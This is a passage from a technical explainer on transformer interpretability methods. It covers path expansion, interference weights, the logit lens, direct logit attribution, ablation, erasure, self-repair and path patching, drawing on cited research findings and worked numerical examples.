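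where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is zero if head $a$ writes only in directions that $b$'s key ignores. Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^b$, and V-composition uses $W_{OV}^b$. They then subtract the score expected from random matrices of the same shape.

The original diagram of the two-layer model showed only K-composition, and only with a single first-layer head, because of a software bug. To save time, the code changed the order of the matrices in the product, which preserves the trace and eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm. The incorrect values happened to be high for the pattern that induction heads produce and low for other composition. In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is still prominent, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends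 to the last several tokens.

The composition score uses only the weights, so it can't tell how much a path improves predictions. For that, Elhage and colleagues run the model several times:

1. Run it normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in the previous run and saving the new ones. The logits now contain the direct path and all single-head paths.
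4. Repeat. Each run allows paths with one more head.

The drop in loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token, from one run to the next is the improvement due to paths of the added length. In the two-layer model, the two-head paths added little, and among the single-head paths, those through second-layer heads mattered most. Because the attention patterns stay fixed at their normal values, this test covers only V-composition. The induction heads therefore keep attending to the right places in every run, including runs that remove the previous-token head's output from the stream.

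The 144 virtual heads were therefore of little use in this small model. Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter more in larger models, which have many more of them.

### MLP layers and freezing

Path expansion works because applying a linear map to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. An MLP layer's input still splits exactly into terms, as the expansion of a single coefficient showed, but its output doesn't, because the ReLU is nonlinear. In the example with two heads and one threshold, the embedding supplied 0.2, head A 0.9, head B 0.8 and the bias −1.5, giving a coefficient of 0.4. Passing each of the four terms through the ReLU separately and adding the results would give 1.9.

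A researcher can still draw every chain of components through such a model, but the output is no longer the sum of what the chains would produce on their own. Freezing restores the sum for one prompt. On any given prompt, a ReLU memory is either on, and multiplies its input by 1, or off, and multiplies it by 0. If we hold that multiplier fixed, the MLP layer becomes a linear map, and paths can run through it just as they run through a head. In the example, the memory is on, and the four terms add up to exactly 0.4. The bias then starts a path of its own, which begins at the memory and not at a token. (Gated memories also need a convention such as the half rule of Arora and colleagues.)

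The frozen sum exactly describes what happened on that prompt, but it can mispredict the effect of a change. If we remove head A, the frozen memory's coefficient becomes −0.5, while in the real model the ReLU makes it 0. Frozen attention has the same limitation, since removing a component that feeds a query or key would change the real attention pattern.

### The number of paths and the choice of unit

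The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer. In each block, a path can go through one of the heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP layer or skip it. This gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per block and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, sequences of components. The count excludes Q- and K-composition, which would increase it.

The count also leaves out token positions. In the two-layer model with 169 paths, a single-head path that ends at the tenth token can start at any of 10 positions, and a two-head path has 55 combinations of starting and intermediate positions. Counting these separately turns the 169 paths into 1 + 24 × 10 + 144 × 55 = 8,161.

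As Taylor points out, the expansion is useful only if a small share of the terms accounts for most of the model's output. There is some reason to hope so, because heads can use separate subspaces of the stream. But the heads of one layer together usually have about as many dimensions as the stream, so the subspaces used by different layers are likely to overlap somewhat. No one can check 10¹⁷ paths individually, so researchers need ways to search them.

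The count also depends on what you treat as one component. For the same GPT-2 model, ignoring positions:

| Smallest unit | Number of units | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention and MLP layers | 24 | 17 million |
| Heads and MLP layers | 156 | 10¹⁷ |
| Heads and single memories | 37,008 | 10⁵⁵ |

A graph whose nodes are whole layers is small enough that every link can be tested. Gibson and colleagues used such a graph, with separate links for each attention layer's query, key and value. They took one link at a time, replaced what it carried with its average over many inputs, and measured the change in the output. However, a layer can do many unrelated things at once.

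An attention layer splits naturally into heads, because each head has its own attention pattern and adds its output separately. An MLP layer has no such small set of parts, so a path through "the MLP layer of block 9" doesn't show which of the layer's thousands of memories were involved.

We can learn that from single memories, or neurons, which are also a less arbitrary choice than single coordinates of the residual stream. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the model's design picks out individual neurons. But we could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's outputs. Arora and colleagues found small circuits made of neurons, but most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

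Learned features, such as those of a transcoder, are usually easier to interpret. But a transcoder only approximates the MLP layer it replaces, so an error term has to account for the difference.

Any of these units can be defined with or without a token position. Positions are essential for following a fact from the company's name to the end of one prompt, but they make it harder to describe what a circuit does across prompts of different lengths.

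### Large virtual weights that hardly matter

A large virtual weight can have almost no effect on the output. Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic studied this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and multiplied out all of the approximately 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

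Turner and colleagues give the example of the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The model's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, but its residual stream has only 256 dimensions, so the vectors of different tokens must overlap. As a result, multiplying the matrices produces large weights between some unrelated tokens. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

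Because of the softmax, such weights do little harm to the model's predictions. Suppose a token's logit is 10 below that of the leading candidate. Adding 3 raises its probability from about 0.005% to 0.09%, which barely changes the prediction. But if two candidates are at 50% each, adding just 0.5 to one of them raises it to 62%. A path's effect on a token's probability therefore depends on what the other paths add to the same logit. In the "ACETYLCHOLINE" example, none of the direct, attention and MLP paths ranked "E" first, but "E" had the highest total because all three gave it a fairly high score.

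Turner and colleagues therefore measured two things for each weight. Its effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities change when the weight is removed, averaged over the training text. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. The largest weights aren't always misleading, though. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they promoted parts of Chinese characters and were very helpful.

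Two large paths can also cancel. One feature that was active on line breaks depended on the current token and on what the attention heads copied from earlier code. Its largest positive inputs on the direct path came from token positions, which on their own suggest that it tracks position. But position information also reached the feature through the heads, with almost exactly the opposite sign, so the two contributions added up to nearly a constant.

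When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of weights, the loss rose by only about 0.01, so the probability given to the correct token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by about 0.07. Choosing which weights to remove by size worked far worse. Even so, roughly half of a random sample of weights were at least slightly helpful, so filtering alone leaves far too many to read. The researchers suspect that a better choice of unit would help more than a better filter. Some groups are already trying to split the weight matrices into learned parts to use instead of heads and neurons.

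### Models without a plain residual sum

The analysis so far assumes that components add their outputs to one stream with equal weight. This assumption does not hold for DeepSeek-V4, which uses parallel streams in a design known as hyper-connections.

In the notation used earlier for that model, what component $l$ reads from an earlier component $i$ is $i$'s output multiplied by a single number:

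$$g_{i \to l} = A_l\, B_{l-1} \cdots B_{i+1}\, C_i.$$

In an ordinary transformer this number is always 1. Here it depends on the prompt, so the weights alone don't determine how strongly one component can read another. When the mixing matrices are frozen, each link in a path gains one extra factor. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps all entries of these matrices non-negative, so the factor can strengthen or weaken a link but can't reverse its sign. Without such constraints, the factors can become extreme. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that the product of mixing matrices could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times in a 27-billion-parameter model.

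The extra streams may matter less in practice than the equations suggest. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) trained small models with four streams and found that they behaved almost like ordinary transformers. After the first few layers, the streams hardly mixed, and the components read mostly from a single stream and wrote mostly to that same stream. Turning off the mixing in most layers barely changed the medium-sized model's performance on similar text.

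Other models seem to use their streams more evenly. In a 781-million-parameter model, *Ablate and Rescue* froze the mixing matrices, set two streams to zero and then restored one of them. For one pair, restoring one stream undid 84% of the change in the model's output, and restoring the other undid 59%. Both streams therefore carried useful information, much of it the same. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) found that each stream's importance varied with the prompt, with little sign of a dominant stream.

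Attention Residuals, the design in Kimi K3, compute their weights with a softmax over earlier layers, so researchers can read the weight of each link directly. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version that needs fewer resources and adds up the outputs of four consecutive transformer blocks. Later layers can then weight only the group total, so paths from all components in the group share the same weight.

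Reading these weights is not enough to explain the model. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) compared a model trained with this design from the start to an ordinary model to which the researchers had added preset weights favouring recent layers. Both models' weights could be inspected, but those in the ordinary model only reproduced the preset schedule. In the model trained with the design, blocking particular groups of sources had distinct effects at particular depths.

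## What goes wrong when components are read one at a time

Even the smallest GPT-2 has about 10¹⁷ paths through its components, so researchers usually start with quicker methods. They decode the residual stream partway through the model, decode what one component writes to it, or remove one component and see what changes. Each method gives a correct result for a narrow question, but researchers make mistakes when they treat that result as an account of the component's role in the whole model.

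### Three quick measurements

The logit lens applies the model's final steps to the stream at an intermediate block. If $x^\ell$ is the stream after block $\ell$ at some position, the lens computes

$$\text{lens}^\ell = W_U\,\text{LN}(x^\ell).$$

The logit lens gives exactly what the model would output if the remaining blocks added nothing. Comparing the results across blocks shows where a token's score rises and falls. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, applies the lens before each attention layer and each MLP layer to find where the correct answer's score drops.

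But the remaining blocks do add to the residual stream. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information they rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token. The lens also assumes that middle layers store information in the format $W_U$ expects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the method unreliable for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. On one GPT-Neo prompt, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. The paper's "tuned lens" adds a learned translation for each layer, and its predictions come much closer to the model's final output.

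A newer variant, the J-lens, uses derivatives instead. *Silent Dissent* (2026) gives the formula as

$$W_U\,\text{LN}(J_\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^L}{\partial x^\ell}\right].$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change in the stream at block $\ell$ changes the stream at the last block, averaged over generic text. It therefore includes the average influence of later heads and MLP layers, but not their behaviour on a particular prompt.

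Direct logit attribution decodes one component's output instead of the whole stream. For a component that writes the vector $c$ at the final position, its contribution to the logit of token $t$ is

$$\text{DE}_c(t) = \frac{w_t \cdot c}{\sigma},$$

where $w_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for that token and $\sigma$ is the divisor of the final normalisation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, show that this is the component's direct effect: the amount the logit would lose if $c$ became zero while every other component and the divisor kept their normal values. Researchers often apply the formula to the difference between two tokens' logits, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

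Components' contributions to a prediction can be positive or negative, and they largely cancel. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured them for individual MLP units and single channels of attention heads in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token totaled a median of seven times the net, so 1 logit of net support is what remains of about 8 logits for the token and 7 against it. The number of components that "explain" a prediction therefore depends on whether their contributions are divided by the sum of absolute values or by the net. The first method gives between 3,000 and 200,000 components. With the second, 53 components carry 90% of a prediction in Oskin's main model, which has the same design as the smallest GPT-2.

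Ablation replaces the component's output with some other vector $\tilde{c}$ and lets the rest of the model recompute:

$$\text{TE}_c(t) = \text{logit}_t(c \to \tilde{c}) - \text{logit}_t.$$

The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation). The resulting change in the logit is the total effect of that replacement. If no later component read $c$ and the divisor stayed the same, zero ablation would lower the logit by exactly the direct effect. Any difference between the total effect of zero ablation and the direct effect therefore comes from later components or from normalisation.

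Consider four things a later component might do after a head writes at the final position. The numbers are changes to one token's logit, with normalisation left out.

| What the later component does | Head's direct effect | Later component's direct effect | Effect of removing the head | Same, with the later component held at its normal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the head's output and writes −0.9 times it | +2.0 | −1.8 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
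| Writes −1.8 for an unrelated reason | +2.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Writes +1.8 only if the head's output is missing | +2.0 | 0 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| Writes +1.5 only if the head's output is present | 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

The first row shows erasure. The head adds 2.0 to the logit and the later component removes 1.8, so the logit ends up only 0.2 higher than it would be without the head. Direct logit attribution still assigns the head the full 2.0. The logit lens would show the logit rising by 2.0 and then falling by 1.8.

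Attribution can't distinguish erasure from unrelated opposition, because the direct effects are the same, but ablation can. Ablation can't distinguish erasure from a backup that takes over when the head fails, because ablation gives −0.2 for both, but their direct effects differ. In the last row, attribution gives the head no credit, although the whole 1.5 depends on it.

### Erasure

Elhage and colleagues had seen only hints that some components clear out what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four blocks and a 512-dimensional stream. To follow one component's output through the model, they used a projection ratio,

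$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

where $b$ is what the component wrote and $a$ is the stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present, and 0 means that nothing is left in that direction.

For one head in the first block, the ratio stayed near 1 until the end of the second block, then fell to about 0.12 after the third block's attention layer. The researchers then set $a$ to the output of each later component. Six of the eight heads in the third block had negative ratios, and together they removed 90.7% of the first head's output in the median case.

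A negative ratio alone doesn't show that the six heads were responding to the first one. Janiak and colleagues therefore subtracted the first head's output from what the six heads read through their values and changed nothing else. The ratio after the third block's attention layer then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on reading that output.

They also measured how erasure distorts direct logit attribution. Across 30 samples of training text, they took the part of the six heads' output that depended on the first head and compared its direct effect with the first head's own. The correlation was −0.70, and on average the six heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution.

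Finally, the researchers looked for prompts on which attribution would mislead. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Attribution gave the first head a sizeable share of the preference for "bottom" over "top", but the share stayed the same when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text. The head's output happened to align with "bottom" regardless of the prompt. The same replacement strongly changed the apparent contributions of four other heads, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

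This is one head in a very small model, chosen because it showed the effect well. The best evidence for larger models comes from *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which measured the cosine similarity between different blocks' contributions to the stream (attention and MLP output together) over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring blocks had an average similarity of about −0.2. If two neighbouring contributions are equally long, the second then removes about a fifth of the first. Blocks further apart showed no such opposition. In GPT-2 and Phi, neighbouring blocks didn't show it either, so results on GPT-2, the most common test model in the field, may understate how much erasure there is in other models.

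To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled one block's contribution before the next block read it. The opposition rose and fell almost linearly with the size of the contribution. In a sample of cases with strong opposition, the next block cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others. The researchers suggest that each block adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, though they did not test this.

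In some models, a reading taken partway through includes content that the next block cancels. The signs are a large direct effect followed by a large opposite one, or a logit-lens score that peaks before the last block. The projection ratio measures how much of a component's output survives. Cutting the link between the two components, as Janiak and colleagues did, shows whether the later one responds to the earlier one. An easier check is to change the prompt so that a different answer is correct and see whether the component's direct effect changes too.

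### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For most layers and prompts, the layer's direct effect, as measured by direct attribution, was larger than the effect of ablating it. They had expected ablation to have at least as large an effect, since removing a layer takes away its direct contribution and may also break later layers.

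Google DeepMind researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then recomputed every later layer's direct effect. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its support for the answer, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the leading token's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, they explained 92% of the variance in how later layers' direct effects changed. Another team had earlier reported a similar effect in the smallest GPT-2 and suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Google DeepMind, however, trained its model without dropout.

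Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to individual heads and ordinary text, using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

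Part of this repair involves no other component. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that is left. For a head with no later components to react to it, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after ablation. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the divisor has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

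Averaged over many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere in the paper, Rushing and Nanda say that normalisation accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they describe that figure as a rough indication. The kind of ablation also matters. For one head in the smallest Pythia model they studied, the normalisation divisor shrank on about 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation.

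Some of the remaining repair comes from a few MLP memories that oppose the head and stop when it is removed, as in the erasure row of the table. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 memories each, the single most important memory restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. No fixed group of memories was responsible for this repair. In the smaller Pythia model, no memory was among the top ten for more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda give no overall share for these memories, because slight changes to the experiment could easily alter the figure. They also suspect that many other memories changed slightly in both directions, and that these changes largely cancelled out.

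When self-repair occurs, the ablated component has a large direct effect but a small ablation effect. Researchers can detect this by recomputing every later component's direct effect after the ablation, or by repeating the ablation with later components and the normalisation divisor frozen.

### Backups that look irrelevant

A component that does nothing until another one fails is harder to find. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using a common task in which a model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". In the smallest GPT-2, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the prompt. Removing all three changed the right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate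 effects added together.

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its derivative and the effect of removing it alone, so no score built from these quantities in the intact model can separate the two. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard score from the intact model and 50% for guessing. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the selected heads at their normal outputs, the correct name's lead fell sharply, which confirms that those heads had been compensating for the missing name movers.

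### Disputes about what self-repair is and how large it is

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later units oppose the signal all the time, and that removing it by ablation merely releases that opposition. On this account, the word "repair" is misleading because it suggests that the model detects damage and reacts.

They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP memories carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers did not simply delete these memories. They varied the signal along a scale $\lambda$, where +1 is its normal value, 0 carries no information about the answer, and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. They then measured each later unit's contribution $E$ at several points. A backup that switches on after a failure should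 stay flat and then jump. A unit that always responds to the signal should follow a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these units, which means they counteract the signal. Lines fitted at three points predicted the units' contributions at points in between, typically to within 9% of each unit's range. Slopes also tended to be steeper where the memory's output weights aligned with the later unit's input weights, so the weights can be used to partly predict which units will seem to repair the damage.

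On the name task in GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. This can still be compatible with the idea of dormant backups. A head with an own contribution of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5 contributes nothing when $\lambda$ is 1, 0.5 when it is 0, and 1.0 when it is −1. It looks dormant in the intact model even though it responds to the signal throughout. For the true-or-false task, the evidence favours constant opposition over a special repair mechanism. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose their units for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the results don't rule out other mechanisms elsewhere.

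They also attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure. The difference may arise because replacing a memory's activation with its value for the opposite answer does not necessarily shorten the residual stream vector, whereas deleting a head's output often does.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate the sources of repair with an exact sum. They remove heads that copy the correct name and write

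$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution removed and $H$ is the loss that remains at the output. Suppression heads lower the score of a name the model is already predicting, and $R$ is the support regained because they now do this less. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. When ten heads were removed from the largest GPT-2, total repair was 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and other components for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation.

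When the same direct contribution, 0.5 logits, was removed from Pythia models of different sizes, the 410-million-parameter model recovered all of it and ended about 0.05 logits above its normal score. The 12-billion-parameter model stayed about 0.38 logits below its normal score. One reason is that suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the small model can recover more when these heads subtract less.

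Later heads can still limit the damage from ablation when their net response is small, so this doesn't establish that ablation becomes more trustworthy as models grow. In a second test on the 12-billion-parameter model, the other heads' contributions rose by a net 0.07 logits after ablation. When Gupta and colleagues held a selected group of those heads at their normal outputs, the loss grew by about 0.30. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.30 also includes those heads' effects on later components. Opposing changes may also partly cancel in the net figure, which Gupta and colleagues suggest but did not test. These results come from one simple task, and the Chinchilla results show that a 7-billion-parameter model can restore most of a loss when researchers ablate whole attention layers on factual prompts.

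### Components with no direct effect

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a component because it adds nothing directly to the logits. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them had large total effects. One reason is that a component writing at an earlier position can affect the final logits only through an attention head.

A head can affect the answer indirectly through a later MLP layer. Suppose a head's output is at right angles to the answer's row of $W_U$, so its direct effect is zero, but it adds 1.5 to the match with a later memory's key. The memory's bias is −1.0 and nothing else matches its key, so its coefficient is 0.5 with the head and 0 without it. If the memory adds 3 logits to the answer per unit of coefficient, removing the head lowers the answer's logit by 1.5. Direct attribution assigns this whole effect to the memory.

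A component can also affect the answer's logit indirectly, by changing a later head's attention pattern. Suppose a later head would add 2.0 to the logit if it attended fully to one position. An early component raises that attention weight from 0.1 to 0.9, which increases the later head's contribution from 0.2 to 1.8. Removing the early component therefore lowers the logit by 1.6, even though it wrote nothing that resembles the answer. The previous-token head that feeds an induction head works this way.

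Decoding such an output into words may not help either. Oskin tried to predict how strongly components in the middle of the model drive the later ones that read them. Decoding the earlier component through $W_U$ gave a correlation of −0.02. The correlation rose to 0.28 when Oskin described both components in the coordinates of the later component's layer, a modest result but clearly better than a random control.

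Ranking components by single ablations has a related weakness. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) tested this on a transformer that finds formulas to fit numerical data. It first measured the effect of replacing each component alone. Starting from a model with every component replaced, it then restored them in order of that effect. The first 50 brought no improvement, and a working circuit needed almost all of the components. A component restored on its own can do little if those that supply its input are still missing. (The paper calls its ranking "direct logit attribution", but the scores come from replacing components, not from decoding their outputs.)

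A direct effect near zero and a large ablation effect indicate that a component acts indirectly. To locate the route, a researcher can repeat the ablation while freezing one later quantity at a time. If freezing a memory's coefficient removes most of the damage, the effect ran through that memory. If freezing a head's attention weights does so, the component was controlling where the head attends. If freezing those weights leaves the damage but freezing the head's whole output removes it, the head was copying what the component wrote. Path patching applies the same idea to one chosen link at a time.

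## Testing a path by hand with path patching

Path patching measures how much a model's behaviour depends on what one component passes to another. A researcher runs the model on one prompt but replaces the signal along one path with the signal from a second, slightly different prompt. If the answer changes, that path carries information about the difference between the prompts. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to trace a circuit in the smallest GPT-2 model. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths.

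### The procedure

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the smallest GPT-2 puts most of its probability on two-digit endings above 32. To find out how the 32 affects the prediction, a researcher would do the following:

1. Choose a behaviour and a metric. The next token should have clear right and wrong values, and the metric should be continuous so that it registers small changes. Here it could be the total probability of endings above 32 minus the total probability of the others.
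2. Pair the prompt with a counterfactual that differs as little as possible, such as the same sentence with 1701 in place of 1732.
3. Run the model on both prompts and save every component's output.
4. Pick a sender and a receiver. Compute what the receiver's input would be if the sender's output came from the counterfactual prompt and all other outputs came from the original.
5. Run the original prompt again with this altered input at the receiver. The sender's other readers still get its original output, and everything after the receiver recomputes as usual.
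6. Compare the metric with its normal value.
7. Repeat for every possible sender. Then make the senders with the largest effects the next receivers, and continue back towards the tokens.

The first receiver is normally the logits. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so each receiver needs at most 156 tests, which is manageable compared with testing all 10¹⁷ paths through the model.

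Testing one sender at a time makes the search smaller, but it can fail when the effect is spread across many senders. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for the heads in Gemma-3-27B that carry information about a rhyme to the line break before the next line. Replacing the output of any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, but replacing five heads together reproduced about three-quarters of the effect of overwriting the whole residual stream at the best layer.

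### How activation patching differs

Activation patching is the older and simpler technique. It replaces a component's output with the value from another prompt and lets every later component react. (When the other prompt supplies the replacement for an intact run, this is the resample ablation described earlier.)

A small example shows how the two techniques can give different numbers. Suppose a model has one head and one MLP layer. The head writes a vector with strength 2 on the original prompt and nothing on the counterfactual prompt. Each unit of strength directly adds 1 to the answer's logit. The MLP layer has a single memory with the coefficient ReLU(strength − 0.5), and each unit of the coefficient adds 2 to the logit. On the original prompt, the head directly adds 2 to the logit and the memory adds 1.5 × 2 = 3.

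| Intervention | From the head | From the MLP layer | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 | – |
| Activation patching of the head | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Path patching, head → logit | 0 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Path patching, head → MLP layer → logit | 2 | 0 | 2 | −3 |

Activation patching correctly gives −5 as the head's total effect but doesn't show which paths carry it. It would also give −5 if the head added nothing directly and the MLP layer supplied all 5. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this as an ambiguity between mediation, where a second component passes on the effect of the first, and amplification, where the first acts directly and the second boosts or dampens its effect.

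The two path effects add up to −5 only because the logit here is a plain sum with no threshold.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make the idea precise by giving each path its own copy of the input. Leaving out the unembedding, write $f_0$ for the head and $f_1$ for the MLP layer. The model computes

$$G(x) = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big).$$

The input appears four times, once per path, so we can label the copies:

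$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big).$$

Setting only $x_1$ to the counterfactual prompt patches the head's direct path. Setting only $x_3$ patches its path through the MLP layer, and setting both is the same as activation patching. A researcher can also test several paths at once by running those paths on the original prompt and all others on the counterfactual.

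Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads this way in an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. On their scale, 0% means an account does no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means it reproduces the model's loss on every example. The standard account, with one previous-token head feeding the key and plain embeddings feeding the query and value, scored 28.2%. Adding paths in which first-layer heads pass on the token at their own position raised the score to 48.6%, and allowing matches on the last three tokens raised it to 55.2%. One of the induction heads also seemed to repeat earlier words that were likely to recur, regardless of what came before them. With the paths for that behaviour included, the score was 73.5%.

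### Choosing the counterfactual and the replacement

Patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to find where the model handles the landmark, and with an Italian version of the sentence to find where it stores the language. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching won't find components that establish that the answer is a country, because they do the same thing in both.

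The result also depends on what replaces a component's output. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results. Replacing an output with its average over a set of prompts removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the effect depends on the set. In Wang and colleagues' task, one name always appears twice. An average over such prompts would preserve the information that a name was repeated, which the model uses, so they averaged over prompts with three different names.

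Another option is to add random noise to the embeddings. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared noise with counterfactual prompts on sentences of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", which GPT-2 continues with a number 88.1% of the time. When one head in the middle of the model received a noisy version of N, the share fell to 82.5%. When the head received a different number instead, the share was 88.0%. They suggest that the head recognises that the token is a number but does not carry its value, so only noise disrupts it. A researcher who used only noise might include the head in a circuit for comparing numbers.

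*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that the results depend on the kind of corruption. It recommends replacing tokens with similar ones, and gives tentative evidence that some other corruptions push the model into states it doesn't normally enter.

### The direction of patching

The procedure above, called noising, inserts counterfactual values into a run on the original prompt to test whether a signal is necessary. Denoising inserts original values into a run on the counterfactual prompt to test whether they are enough to restore the answer.

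Noising and denoising can find different components. The memory described earlier activates only when heads A and B both write to it. If neither head writes on the counterfactual prompt, noising either one switches the memory off, so noising finds both heads. Denoising only one leaves the sum below the threshold, so denoising one head at a time misses them. The pattern reverses when either of two heads is enough, as with backup heads. Noising one has no effect because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the answer.

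Denoising a late component can also restore the answer without revealing what that component depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover the answer, since the saved value already reflects both words. Restoring only the head's output or only the embedding of "Peace" does not recover it.

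### Queries, keys and values

When the receiver is an attention head, a researcher can patch its query, key or value separately. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) patches the value at the attended position to test whether the head copies what the sender wrote there, and patches the query at the head's own position to test whether the sender influences where the head attends.

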